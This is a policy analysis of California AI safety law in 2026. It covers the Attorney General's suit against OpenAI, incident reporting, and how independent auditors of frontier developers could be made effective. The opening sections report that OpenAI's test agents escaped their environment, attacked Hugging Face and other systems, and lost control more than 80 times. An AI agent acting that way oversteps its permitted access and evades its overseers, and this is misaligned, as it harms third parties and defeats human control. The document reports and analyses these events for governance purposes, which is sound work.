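The most serious event of the year occurred in July 2026, when AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own, got out of an OpenAI test environment and onto the public internet. They attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents running on experimental models. OpenAI says it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

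Calvin told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that this was "the first very big example" of an AI system breaking out in a way its creator hadn't intended. In 2024, eight members of Congress from California urged Newsom to reject SB 1047, calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical".

OpenAI made the escape public the same month, but SB 53 apparently didn't require it to tell the state. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the state said the hack didn't meet the law's reporting threshold. Under SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury.

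ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* says the law requires reports only in cases of physical harm. This overlooks the category for models that deceive their developers. The agents' attack on another company's computers in July might have fallen into that category, but only if they had also deceived OpenAI and the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

SB 1047 would probably have required OpenAI to report the incident within 72 hours. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could still have argued that the risk hadn't demonstrably increased.

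European law was stricter than California's in this case. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concluded that the incident was reportable under the EU's AI Act, although similar future incidents may not be.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes two of the company's suggestions. Developers would have to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and strengthen their cybersecurity throughout a model's development. Both changes would address weaknesses that the attack exposed, but developers would still be checking themselves.

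### The Attorney General sues OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta already had some influence over OpenAI independent of SB 53. He was one of the officials who approved the company's restructuring in 2025, and he signed a binding agreement with it that included security commitments. One commitment was an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report.

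Bonta's investigation became public in early September 2026, and his office later sent OpenAI subpoenas. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

The first page of the complaint cites two laws. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances, meaning activities that endanger or interfere with the community at large. Bonta wants civil penalties and a court order requiring OpenAI to stop the dangerous conduct.

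SB 53 isn't one of the two laws, but it could still matter in the case, because prosecutors can use the Unfair Competition Law against a business that breaks another statute. Still, California chose to lead its case over a loss of control at an AI developer with much older and broader laws. A likely reason is that SB 53 mostly punishes missing documents, broken promises and false statements, with fairly small fines. Under nuisance law, Bonta can argue that the testing itself was dangerous, whatever OpenAI had promised.

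His main allegations are that OpenAI:

- tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape from
- assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight
- ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had already escaped
- failed to follow its own internal policies.

Bonta also alleges that the July attack was one of many incidents. He says OpenAI's agents attacked or entered software code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases containing health information, and compromised some of OpenAI's own critical systems. The company told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure doesn't show how far the agents got or what they did, so some of those episodes may have been minor.

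According to Focal News, the suit also accuses OpenAI of failing to disclose the July episode and related incidents promptly. Bonta further accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). He wants details of every incident the company knows about.

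OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, also quotes Pusateri as saying that the company takes misalignment seriously and has worked constructively with Bonta's office. (Misalignment is the industry's term for a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend.)

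Pusateri's complaint about being singled out has some basis. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) covers incidents at Google, Anthropic and Meta as well as OpenAI. But even if other companies also lost control of models, that wouldn't disprove the charge that OpenAI misled people about its precautions. A court will have to decide whether Bonta can prove it.

### Would an auditor have caught the problem?

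An auditor would almost certainly not have discovered the attack on Hugging Face before the company did. The attack lasted less than three days, and an auditor who visits a few times a year can't watch every experiment.

An auditor might have found the weaknesses that made the attack possible. Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed warning signs for weeks and broke its own policies, and a basic compliance audit checks whether staff follow company policies. An auditor who examined the test environment in the spring of 2026 could also have asked who was watching the agents and what would happen if one reached the internet. Johnson reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. An auditor with technical expertise might have questioned whether such monitoring was enough.

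SB 1047's audit would have been of limited help here. The bill's risk assessments applied only when a developer wanted to use a model for something other than training or reasonable evaluation, and the July agents were running in a research and testing environment. Its cybersecurity duty was mainly to protect models from intruders rather than to contain them. An auditor could have checked the shutdown procedure and the developer's own safety plan, but would have had little to enforce if the plan didn't cover escapes from testing.

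The case for an audit is stronger for the 80 other losses of control. If OpenAI kept records of them, an auditor with a right to the company's unredacted materials could have asked for the list and might have reported it. The Attorney General could then have asked for the full report. Instead, Bonta had to open an investigation, send subpoenas and, by his account, accept redacted copies. A company that resists subpoenas might resist an auditor too, but under SB 1047 withholding the necessary materials would itself have been a violation.

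### Incident reports and whistleblowers

The Midas Project worked from published documents, and OpenAI made the July attack public. SB 53's reporting channels are mostly confidential, so their record in 2026 is much harder to judge.

Cal OES's first annual incident report isn't due until 2027, and the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) explained that it will contain only anonymized, combined information. Because the law covers so few companies, Cal OES may have to leave out much of the detail to keep readers from guessing which company had an incident.

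Even a complete count could mislead legislators into thinking little went wrong in 2026. The Hugging Face attack didn't meet the threshold, so an annual report could accurately list no critical safety incidents for that year.

The public can't tell whether OpenAI described any of its earlier losses of control in its confidential summaries of internal risks. If it did, the state may have had some warning before July. If it didn't, the omission may be the system's biggest failure so far, because these summaries are the part of SB 53 most relevant to what went wrong.

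The whistleblower protections are similarly hard to evaluate, because a successful tip may stay confidential for a long time. Neither of the Midas Project's allegations needed a tip, and OpenAI says it heard about the July attack from the victim. The complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees warning of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", but this is a general warning about where AI is heading. To enforce SB 53, the state would need a report that a company skipped a particular test or ignored a particular alarm.

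By the autumn, legislators wanted changes. At an Assembly oversight hearing on SB 53's results on 27 October, they questioned company executives and outside experts about cases in which developers had lost control of agents. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose committee had added the audit to SB 53 in 2025, said it wasn't acceptable to put models "into the wild, and then accept the consequences". She promised a comprehensive set of bills for the next session.

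*California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) also mentions a letter to Newsom that month in which Anthropic wrote that courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks. This would go further than SB 53's fines, even though Anthropic had endorsed the law a year earlier for relying on disclosure.

### The Carnegie report on verification

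On 10 November, six days before Bonta sued, the Carnegie Endowment published a guide to implementing "trust but verify". In it, Ziosi and twelve co-authors describe what they call an evidence dilemma, in which lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may expose the public to serious dangers. They present SB 53 as a way out because it makes companies produce evidence that lawmakers can use to write better rules later.

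Several of the report's contributors helped design the system it assesses or now work for organizations the system affects. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped devise the approach as one of the leaders of the governor's working group, did his part of the report at Carnegie and is now at Anthropic. Michael Chen, another of the writers, now works at Cal OES, the office that receives the companies' reports. Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, has since joined OpenAI. The report discloses all of these moves. These ties don't make its conclusions wrong, but they are relevant to judging them.

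The paper argues that California's early choices, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports, will shape the system for years. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute supports the point about frameworks, since a more detailed one might have left much less to argue about.

They also rely on government bodies to check whether companies' claims are true and their practices effective. The events of 2026 don't justify that much optimism. SB 53 lets the Attorney General sue over a false claim but gives the office no routine way to discover one. The Midas Project found the missing tiers by reading public documents, and Hugging Face discovered the attack because it was the victim. Bonta learned about the other losses of control through an investigation under his general powers. Cal OES may have done more in private, but outsiders can't confirm it.

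The paper doesn't claim that the current arrangement is sufficient. It says California must "strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning the people and organizations able to test models and check companies' claims. It also says the state should make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The recommendation on incidents looked well timed within a week, when Bonta's complaint accused OpenAI of withholding details of incidents it already knew about.

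More assessors would help only if they could see more than the Midas Project could. SB 53 doesn't give outside assessors a right to access a developer's models or records, so a developer that wants to avoid scrutiny can still refuse.

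## What can an audit establish that a company's own disclosures cannot?

The case for giving an outsider a right to look inside an AI company rests on four claims:

- Developers hold most of the evidence about how dangerous their models are.
- They gain when that evidence looks good.
- People outside the company can't check most of what it publishes.
- An auditor with access to the company's records can.

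If all of this is true, an auditor's signature gives the public a reason to believe a safety claim that doesn't depend on trusting the company. The claims about developers are fairly well supported, but the claim about auditors is less certain because it depends on what they can see, what standard they apply and who pays them.

### Do developers hold the evidence, and would they shade it?

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) describes a gap in knowledge between the people who carry out a company's safety plan and almost everyone else, including the company's own directors and senior managers. An audit could therefore inform them as well as the public.

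Outsiders can sometimes find evidence on their own. Hugging Face knew about the July 2026 attack before OpenAI did, and anyone can test a model once it is on sale. But test logs, security arrangements and unreleased models stay inside the company.

Developers also have a reason to prefer good test results, since a bad one can delay a product while a competitor sells its own. This incentive doesn't prove that they are dishonest. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the highest cybersecurity risk rating in its own framework, which suggests that it doesn't always hide bad results.

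Outsiders can check some of what a company discloses. The Midas Project compared OpenAI's published documents and found that the promised risk tiers were missing. But outsiders can't tell whether a published number is true, such as the 48 percent in the biological weapons example. A skeptic could test the public version with similar questions, but without the original 200, a different score would prove little.

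An auditor could ask for the test log. An audit may also change behavior before it begins. Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and that they sometimes tell reviewers about problems they had kept from senior managers.

However, staff may also keep quiet because they fear retaliation or because their pay depends on a successful launch. Private interviews and anonymous surveys would help, but an auditor would still not know what people had left out.

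### How much would the auditor see?

Homewood and colleagues sort an auditor's possible evidence into four tiers. The table applies them to the biological weapons test.

| Tier | Examples | What it could show about the test |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organization charts, board minutes, published reports | Who is supposed to block a dangerous release |
| Procedural | Written procedures, internal reports, approval emails | What the staff were meant to do, and what they told managers |
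| Operational | Staff interviews, meetings, watching people work | Whether staff follow the procedure in practice |
| Technical | Raw results, system logs, access to the model | Whether the 48 percent is real |

The paper offers companies a "minimalist", a "more ambitious" and a "comprehensive" version of the review. In the minimalist version, the reviewer sees only structural evidence and would learn little more about the test than a careful reader of the company's website. The middle version adds procedural evidence and staff interviews, but the reviewer would still rely on the company's internal account of the score, because the raw results belong to the technical tier. Only the comprehensive version would let the reviewer check the score against those results.

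The paper suggests that leading companies could manage either of the two lighter versions for a first review. That seems realistic, but a reader told that a company had "passed an outside review" would probably assume the review was much more thorough.

Giving auditors more access also creates more risk. The paper describes an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a weakness during a security compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's data. Companies can reduce this risk with supervised reading rooms and a record of every file the auditor opens. Banks and cloud providers already let private firms review their security, so the risk justifies careful access rules but is a weak argument against audits.

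Companies would also have to decide what to do after the review. In the comprehensive version, the company publishes a summary, gives government bodies more detail, and delays certain releases or training runs until it has fixed problems in key areas. The minimalist version requires only a public statement that a review took place.

All this concerns voluntary reviews. By May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to commission them. The paper reasons from other industries and doesn't test its designs on AI companies, so it is better evidence of what a review could examine than of how well one would work.

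### A faithful audit of a poor test

Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its safety plan, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the plan and the way the company carries it out are good enough. The biological weapons test could therefore pass a compliance review even if its questions were badly chosen.

Audits have gone badly in New York City, even though the test there is much simpler. The city's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent "bias audit" every year and publish a summary. The audit compares how often the tool favors applicants of each sex and race. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every report they could find up to November 2024. The 44 reports covered 116 audits.

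The city lets auditors use "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants. In some cases, auditors made up applicants' scores with a random number generator, so their audits did not measure how the tool treats real people.

Missing information was a more common problem. In 83 percent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. American regulators use a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Most of the published ratios met that threshold, but if all the unidentified applicants had belonged to a single group, 70 percent of the ratios could have fallen below it. The researchers acknowledged that this worst case was unlikely. Under a milder assumption, the figure was 28 percent.

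The rules contributed to this. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) explains that they largely left auditors to work out how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. SB 1047's first auditors would have had similar freedom until the state issued its regulations.

Auditors should have easier access to data at a frontier AI developer than at a New York employer. The employers usually lease their hiring tools, so neither they nor their auditors can easily get the vendor's data, while a frontier developer has its own model and test records. But it is far harder to determine whether a model could help someone build a weapon than to count how many women a hiring tool selected.

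Homewood and colleagues warn that a review can become a "box-ticking" exercise if a company's promises are broad enough to cover almost anything it does. They cite Anthropic's 2025 policy, which said the company "may" ask outside experts for advice before certain decisions, so Anthropic would comply whether or not it asked them.

SB 53 already gives developers a reason to promise less, and an audit could strengthen that reason, because a company that broke a precise promise would be more likely to get caught.

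The paper suggests turning each promise into a list of yes-or-no checks, such as whether the company has named two people to monitor a model after release. This would make the auditor's job easier, but a company that writes its own checks could make them easy to pass. Another suggestion is that reviewers report any promise too vague to check. The audit clause that lawmakers cut from SB 53 included this requirement, which was probably its best feature.

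### What happens when the company pays the auditor?

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from an experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator. On paper, no audit firm could inspect a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification.

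The audit system still worked badly. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, well below the cost of taking all the measurements, so some auditors were probably not taking them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state regulator over two years. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for the new system. It had four parts:

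- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more, up to 52,500 rupees, while the least accurate earned 35,000.

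The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end, the researchers also sent engineers to some of those plants to compare the auditors' figures with independent ones.

Under the old system, about 29 percent of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. For soot and other fine particles, auditors reported 7 percent of plants over the limit, while the engineers found 59 percent. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to raise suspicion.

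The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants that hadn't hired them, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the drop.

Plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their pollution. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The likely reason is that the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst offenders. Honest reports seem to have mattered most where a report of high pollution was likely to bring a penalty.

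The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. They also warned that the auditors and the people rechecking them might start to collude over a longer period.

### Would the same changes work for AI developers?

The conflict of interest would carry over to AI audits. Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market in which the audited company didn't hire its own auditor. The conflict might even be stronger in AI, because there are so few companies to audit that an auditor that lost one would lose a large share of the market.

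The bias in AI audits would probably look different, though. Gujarat's auditors were paid so little that they saved money by inventing numbers, while a large frontier developer can afford a proper audit. Its auditor would be more likely to soften the wording, perhaps by calling a weak test an opportunity for improvement instead of a violation, and repeating the test wouldn't expose that.

Rechecks would work best for tests that produce a number, such as the 200 questions, because a second team could compare its score with the developer's. There is no comparable way to recheck an opinion that a developer took "reasonable care".

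Random assignment is less promising. Auditors need a long time to learn how an AI developer works, so changing them every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. Central payment should be easier to copy, since each developer could pay a fee to the state, which would then choose and pay the auditor. Because there are few developers, the state could also recheck some of every company's tests each year.

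So the experiment is good evidence that changing who hires, pays and checks auditors can make them more honest, but its 80 percent figure is a poor guide to how much more honest AI auditors would become.

### New York's missing audits

Even an honest audit does the public little good if the company does not publish it. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the audit reports and applicant notices that New York's law requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

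The other employers may not have broken the law. Employers decide for themselves whether their software counts as a covered tool, and some don't use any. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one.

The published reports looked suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 ratios below four-fifths. Yet people in the auditing industry said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Publishing a bad result could help someone sue the employer for discrimination, which might cost far more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 a day. But in Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, 53 percent of audits had at least one ratio below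 four-fifths, so some bad results do get published.

Enforcement hasn't made up for these weaknesses. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no case in which the city had enforced the law. In December 2025, the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

Much of this wouldn't happen with frontier AI, because a missing report from OpenAI or Google would be hard to overlook. A company near the threshold could still decide that the law didn't cover it, because SB 1047 let developers estimate their own training costs. The temptation to hide bad findings would apply more fully to frontier AI, since an audit report could become evidence against a developer after a disaster.

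### How does SB 1047 compare?

The table sets SB 1047's audit beside the arrangements that these studies tested or recommended.

| Question | Tested or recommended | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | Someone other than the company | The developer |
| Who pays? | A central fund, at a flat rate | The bill set up no fund, so presumably the developer |
| Does anyone recheck the work? | Independent engineers, at random | Nobody had to |
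| What can the auditor see? | Everything up to raw results and the model | "Unredacted materials", with no mention of the model |
| Where does the report go? | A public archive that keeps old versions | The developer publishes it and sends the Attorney General a copy, both redacted |
| What does a bad report lead to? | Penalties, at least for the worst offenders | Possibly a court order, with fines only for harm or an imminent threat |

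SB 1047's audit provisions were strongest on publication. Employers in New York only have to post their audits on their own websites, and some have replaced an old report with a new one at the same address. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General would also have received a copy, which would have made a missing or altered report easier to spot if someone checked.

The bill also partly addressed the problem of weak plans. Each year, a developer would have had to assess the risk that following its own safety plan would not be enough to prevent critical harm. An auditor could at least have checked that the developer had done this assessment, although the developer could have judged its own plan too favorably.

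Auditor independence was SB 1047's weakest point. State regulations could probably have required developers to change auditors every few years, or barred auditors from selling them other services. But the bill told each developer to retain its own auditor, so the state would have struggled to assign auditors itself. The bill relied on fines to keep auditors honest. Gujarat also had severe penalties for dishonest pollution auditors, but they did little good when hardly anyone checked the auditors' readings.

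Rechecking test results would have been the easiest improvement. SB 1047 already required records detailed enough for the tests to be repeated, so lawmakers would only have had to give the state the power and money to choose a few tests each year and have a second team repeat them.

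## Are there enough qualified auditors, and how is California trying to create them?

An auditor who reads a developer's test logs or repeats its tests needs to understand frontier models without working for a company that makes them. Opponents of California's audit bills argued that very few such people exist. TechNet's complaint that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" also appeared in a joint letter with the California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Whether the opponents were right depends a lot on what the auditor has to do.

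### Who examines frontier models now?

A handful of nonprofits and government institutes do most of the serious outside testing. METR studies how well models complete long tasks on their own, and Apollo Research looks for signs that a model will deceive the people in charge of it. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test some models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that these government tests have found safety problems that developers then fixed.

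Taxpayers fund the government institutes, and METR has relied mainly on donations. Some evaluators take money from the developers they assess, and nearly all depend on developers to grant them access voluntarily.

Accounting and security firms have far more staff, but most of these people know how to check a company's controls or break into its network, not how to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Other firms, such as Holistic AI and Babl, audit hiring software, which has little to do with catastrophic risk.

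Outside testing is much more limited than the list of organizations suggests. At the end of 2025, most evaluators had the same access to a model as any paying customer, and only a few got early access or saw internal documents. Evaluators usually worked under confidential contracts, and developers sometimes didn't name them in public reports. They also tended to test a model only once, although the company could change it soon afterward. Very few examined how the company was run, which is the main subject of a compliance audit.

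The closest thing to an audit so far may be METR's review of a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models. Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first examples of the lowest level of audit they propose.

### Four levels of audit

Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy researcher who had doubted the company's motives over SB 53, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. It promotes outside audits of frontier AI, arguing that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework", as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) put it. AVERI had raised $7.5 million and wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Some of the money came from employees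 of leading AI companies.

The institute's paper has 48 authors, including people from METR, Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions, all of which could get work from an audit requirement. Another author works at Fathom, the group that sponsored one of California's two new auditor laws. These affiliations are a reason for some caution about the authors' enthusiasm, but they also mean many of the authors know auditing well.

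They propose four "AI Assurance Levels", or AALs. The higher the level, the less the auditor has to take the company's word for.

| Level | Time | What the auditor gets | What could still go unnoticed | Ready by (forecast of January 2026) | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Gaps between paperwork and practice | Already possible | $300,000 to $600,000 |
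| AAL-2 | Several months | Deeper access to models, samples of test logs, decision records and staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, or careful fraud | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Any system, document or employee the auditor asks for | Very sophisticated deception | Perhaps early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Tricks that nobody has thought of | Perhaps late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

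The paper gives its cost estimates with "very high uncertainty." The dates for the upper three levels also depended on investment, for example in methods that let auditors work without exposing trade secrets.

In the biological weapons example, an AAL-1 auditor could ask the model some questions of its own but would mostly trust the company's account of the 48 percent score. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat a sample of the company's tests, which might include the 200 questions, and check that managers had followed the 60 percent rule. AAL-2 therefore combines a compliance audit with a partial independent rerun of the tests.

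SB 1047's auditor would have had a right to the records that an AAL-2 audit requires, but no clear right to use the model. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

A $1 million audit would cost about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that SB 53 counts as large, so the earlier objection that companies can't afford audits is weak. A clause that lawmakers cut from SB 53 would have fined companies at most $100,000 for skipping an audit if no harm resulted. That is a third of the price of the cheapest audit in the table.

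### How many people would audits need?

Nobody can say precisely whether there are enough qualified auditors, but a rough calculation helps. It depends on several assumptions, and the least well supported is the number of people available.

Brundage and colleagues named seven developers when they compared companies' safety policies: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. That number fits Brookings' estimate that SB 53 applies to five to eight companies.

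If a week of an auditor's time costs $10,000 including overheads, the $1 million for an AAL-2 audit would buy 100 staff-weeks, such as ten people working for ten weeks. That seems generous for a yearly compliance audit with no testing of the model.

Only part of that work needs a specialist in frontier AI. Ordinary auditors can check dates, signatures and approval records, and security firms can examine the protections around model weights. We assume specialists do a third of the work and that each can spend 40 weeks a year on audits.

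To estimate the supply of auditors, suppose that 200 people outside the developers can assess frontier models well, more than half of them in government institutes. These figures are guesses. Most of these people have other work, so assume that a quarter of them, or 50, could move to audits.

Estimating the staff needed for independent reruns requires different assumptions. OpenAI's disputes over SB 53 involved four releases between February and September 2026, so assuming six releases a year for each developer seems reasonable. In 2024, METR's Chris Painter estimated that safety testing took less than ten weeks. Six people working for about eight weeks is roughly 50 staff-weeks, and nearly all six would have to be specialists.

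| | Yearly compliance audit | Full rerun at every release |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 7 | 7 |
| Jobs per year | 7 | 42 |
| Staff-weeks per job | 100 | 50 |
| Total staff-weeks | 700 | 2,100 |
| Share that needs specialists | One third | All |
| Full-time specialists needed | About 6 | About 53 |
| Specialists assumed available | 50 | 50 |

On these assumptions, compliance audits would take about an eighth of the available specialists, while reruns would take slightly more than all of them.

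The first result holds fairly well under more demanding assumptions. With eight developers, three times as much work per audit and specialists doing half of it, the audits would need 30 people. These assumptions fit SB 1047 better because its auditors would have had to judge "reasonable care" as well as read records. If only ten specialists were available instead of 50, the basic audits would still be possible, but the more demanding ones wouldn't.

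The number of specialists needed for reruns depends mostly on how many releases count. It would be about 18 if each developer had to submit only its two most important models a year, and 105 if each released twelve that counted.

The calculation is too optimistic in one way, because it treats specialists as interchangeable. A biologist can't do a cybersecurity expert's job, so a shortage in one field could hold up every audit. Releases also come close together. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, so a team that spent eight weeks auditing the first would have barely finished before the second came out.

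Still, neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 would have required a full rerun at every release, which is where the trade groups' objection applies best. The objection is much weaker against a yearly compliance audit, especially the narrow one that SB 53 would have started in 2030. SB 1047's audits were due to begin in January 2026 without any state rules to guide them, so finding enough auditors would have been hard but probably not impossible.

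Spot checks would be even easier to staff. If the state had a second team repeat three of each developer's tests every year, at four staff-weeks per test, the work would take 84 staff-weeks a year, or about two full-time people.

### What keeps the supply small?

Pay is an obvious problem, since AI companies compete for the same people. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of the work under public supervision, partly because governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts.

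Auditors also face legal risk. An audit firm is usually much poorer than the company it audits, and a developer whose share price fell after a bad report might sue. A sensible firm could therefore turn down the riskiest models, where an audit would be most useful. Like the governor's working group, the paper recommends legal protection for people who test in good faith. The protection would apply only if they followed accepted practices, so that it wouldn't cover careless auditors.

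To establish who counts as qualified, the paper proposes an accreditation program with a basic certificate and extra ones for fields such as biosecurity. It suggests training academics, including graduate students who could use the income. It also recommends an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US body that inspects the auditors of listed companies and can discipline them.

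They also warn against mandating audits too quickly. If the law requires more audits than good auditors can carry out, bad auditors will do the rest. New York's hiring audits are a fair example of this danger.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets a company that has signed it go without an outside evaluator if the company started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and still couldn't find a qualified one. The company then has to justify this in its report to the EU's AI Office.

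California's lawmakers could have put a similar exception into SB 53 instead of cutting the audit requirement. Someone would have had to check that companies using the exception had really looked for an auditor. But the requirement would have stayed in the law and become stricter in practice as more auditors became available.

### SB 813: a state label for good assessors

California chose to work on the supply of auditors first. Lawmakers had removed audit requirements from SB 53 and from bills on medical AI and companion chatbots. In July 2026, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit, what standards they must follow, and how to keep them honest.

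Their evidence for this was the trade groups' own letter, which they trusted a little too much. The letter was about AB 1405, a bill to create part of that framework, and the groups that signed it opposed the bill. If the missing framework had been the groups' real objection, they would have had good reason to support the bill.

The 2025 version of State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have given companies some protection in court if a private body had certified their AI. By July 2026, the bill instead created a seven-member state commission to write two sets of standards, one for basic compliance with the law and one for companies that wanted to show they went well beyond it.

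Lawmakers removed the commission and both sets of standards on 24 August. The Assembly passed the amended bill 67 to 6 on 30 August, as LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records, and Newsom signed it on 9 September.

The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to work out how an auditor can become an independent verification organization, or IVO. An applicant will have to describe its qualifications and the methods it plans to use. The agency has to consider whether the applicant:

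- can assess the risks of an AI system and explain what it measures and how
- has staff with enough technical expertise
- manages its conflicts of interest
- is free from the control of the company it assesses.

An IVO can take payment at market rates from the developer it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out the most direct form of bribery, but the developer still chooses and pays its assessor, the arrangement that worked so badly in Gujarat.

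The agency must also set procedures for suspending an IVO or revoking its status for reasons such as misleading reports or poor cybersecurity. To help identify standards, it must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and on relevant changes in its governance and funding. It can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what it removed and keep the unredacted version for five years.

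These rules cover the IVO's report about itself. SB 813 doesn't require anyone to publish what an IVO found at a developer, or even to send it to the state. It also doesn't give an IVO the right to see a developer's models or records, so access will depend on what the two sides agree to.

The most important clause for developers may be the one about lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Suppose a terrorist used the model from the biological weapons example and the victims' families sued. The developer could cite its audit as evidence that it had been careful, but the court could still find it liable. The clause refers only to the fact of an audit, though a court would presumably also want to know what the auditor found.

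### AB 1405: a register of auditors from 2029

The second law, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the same agency. In earlier versions, this requirement began in 2027.

The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework would almost certainly qualify. A team that only asks a model 200 questions about biology may not need to register, because it tests the model, not the company's controls.

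An auditor must tell the state which California laws it audits under, what standards it applies and why it thinks its methods are reliable. The agency will publish this information, along with a statement that registration isn't an endorsement. The public will be able to report misconduct online.

After each audit, the auditor has to give the company a signed report that includes:

- the scope, the results and the evidence behind them
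- ways to fix any deficiencies, where appropriate
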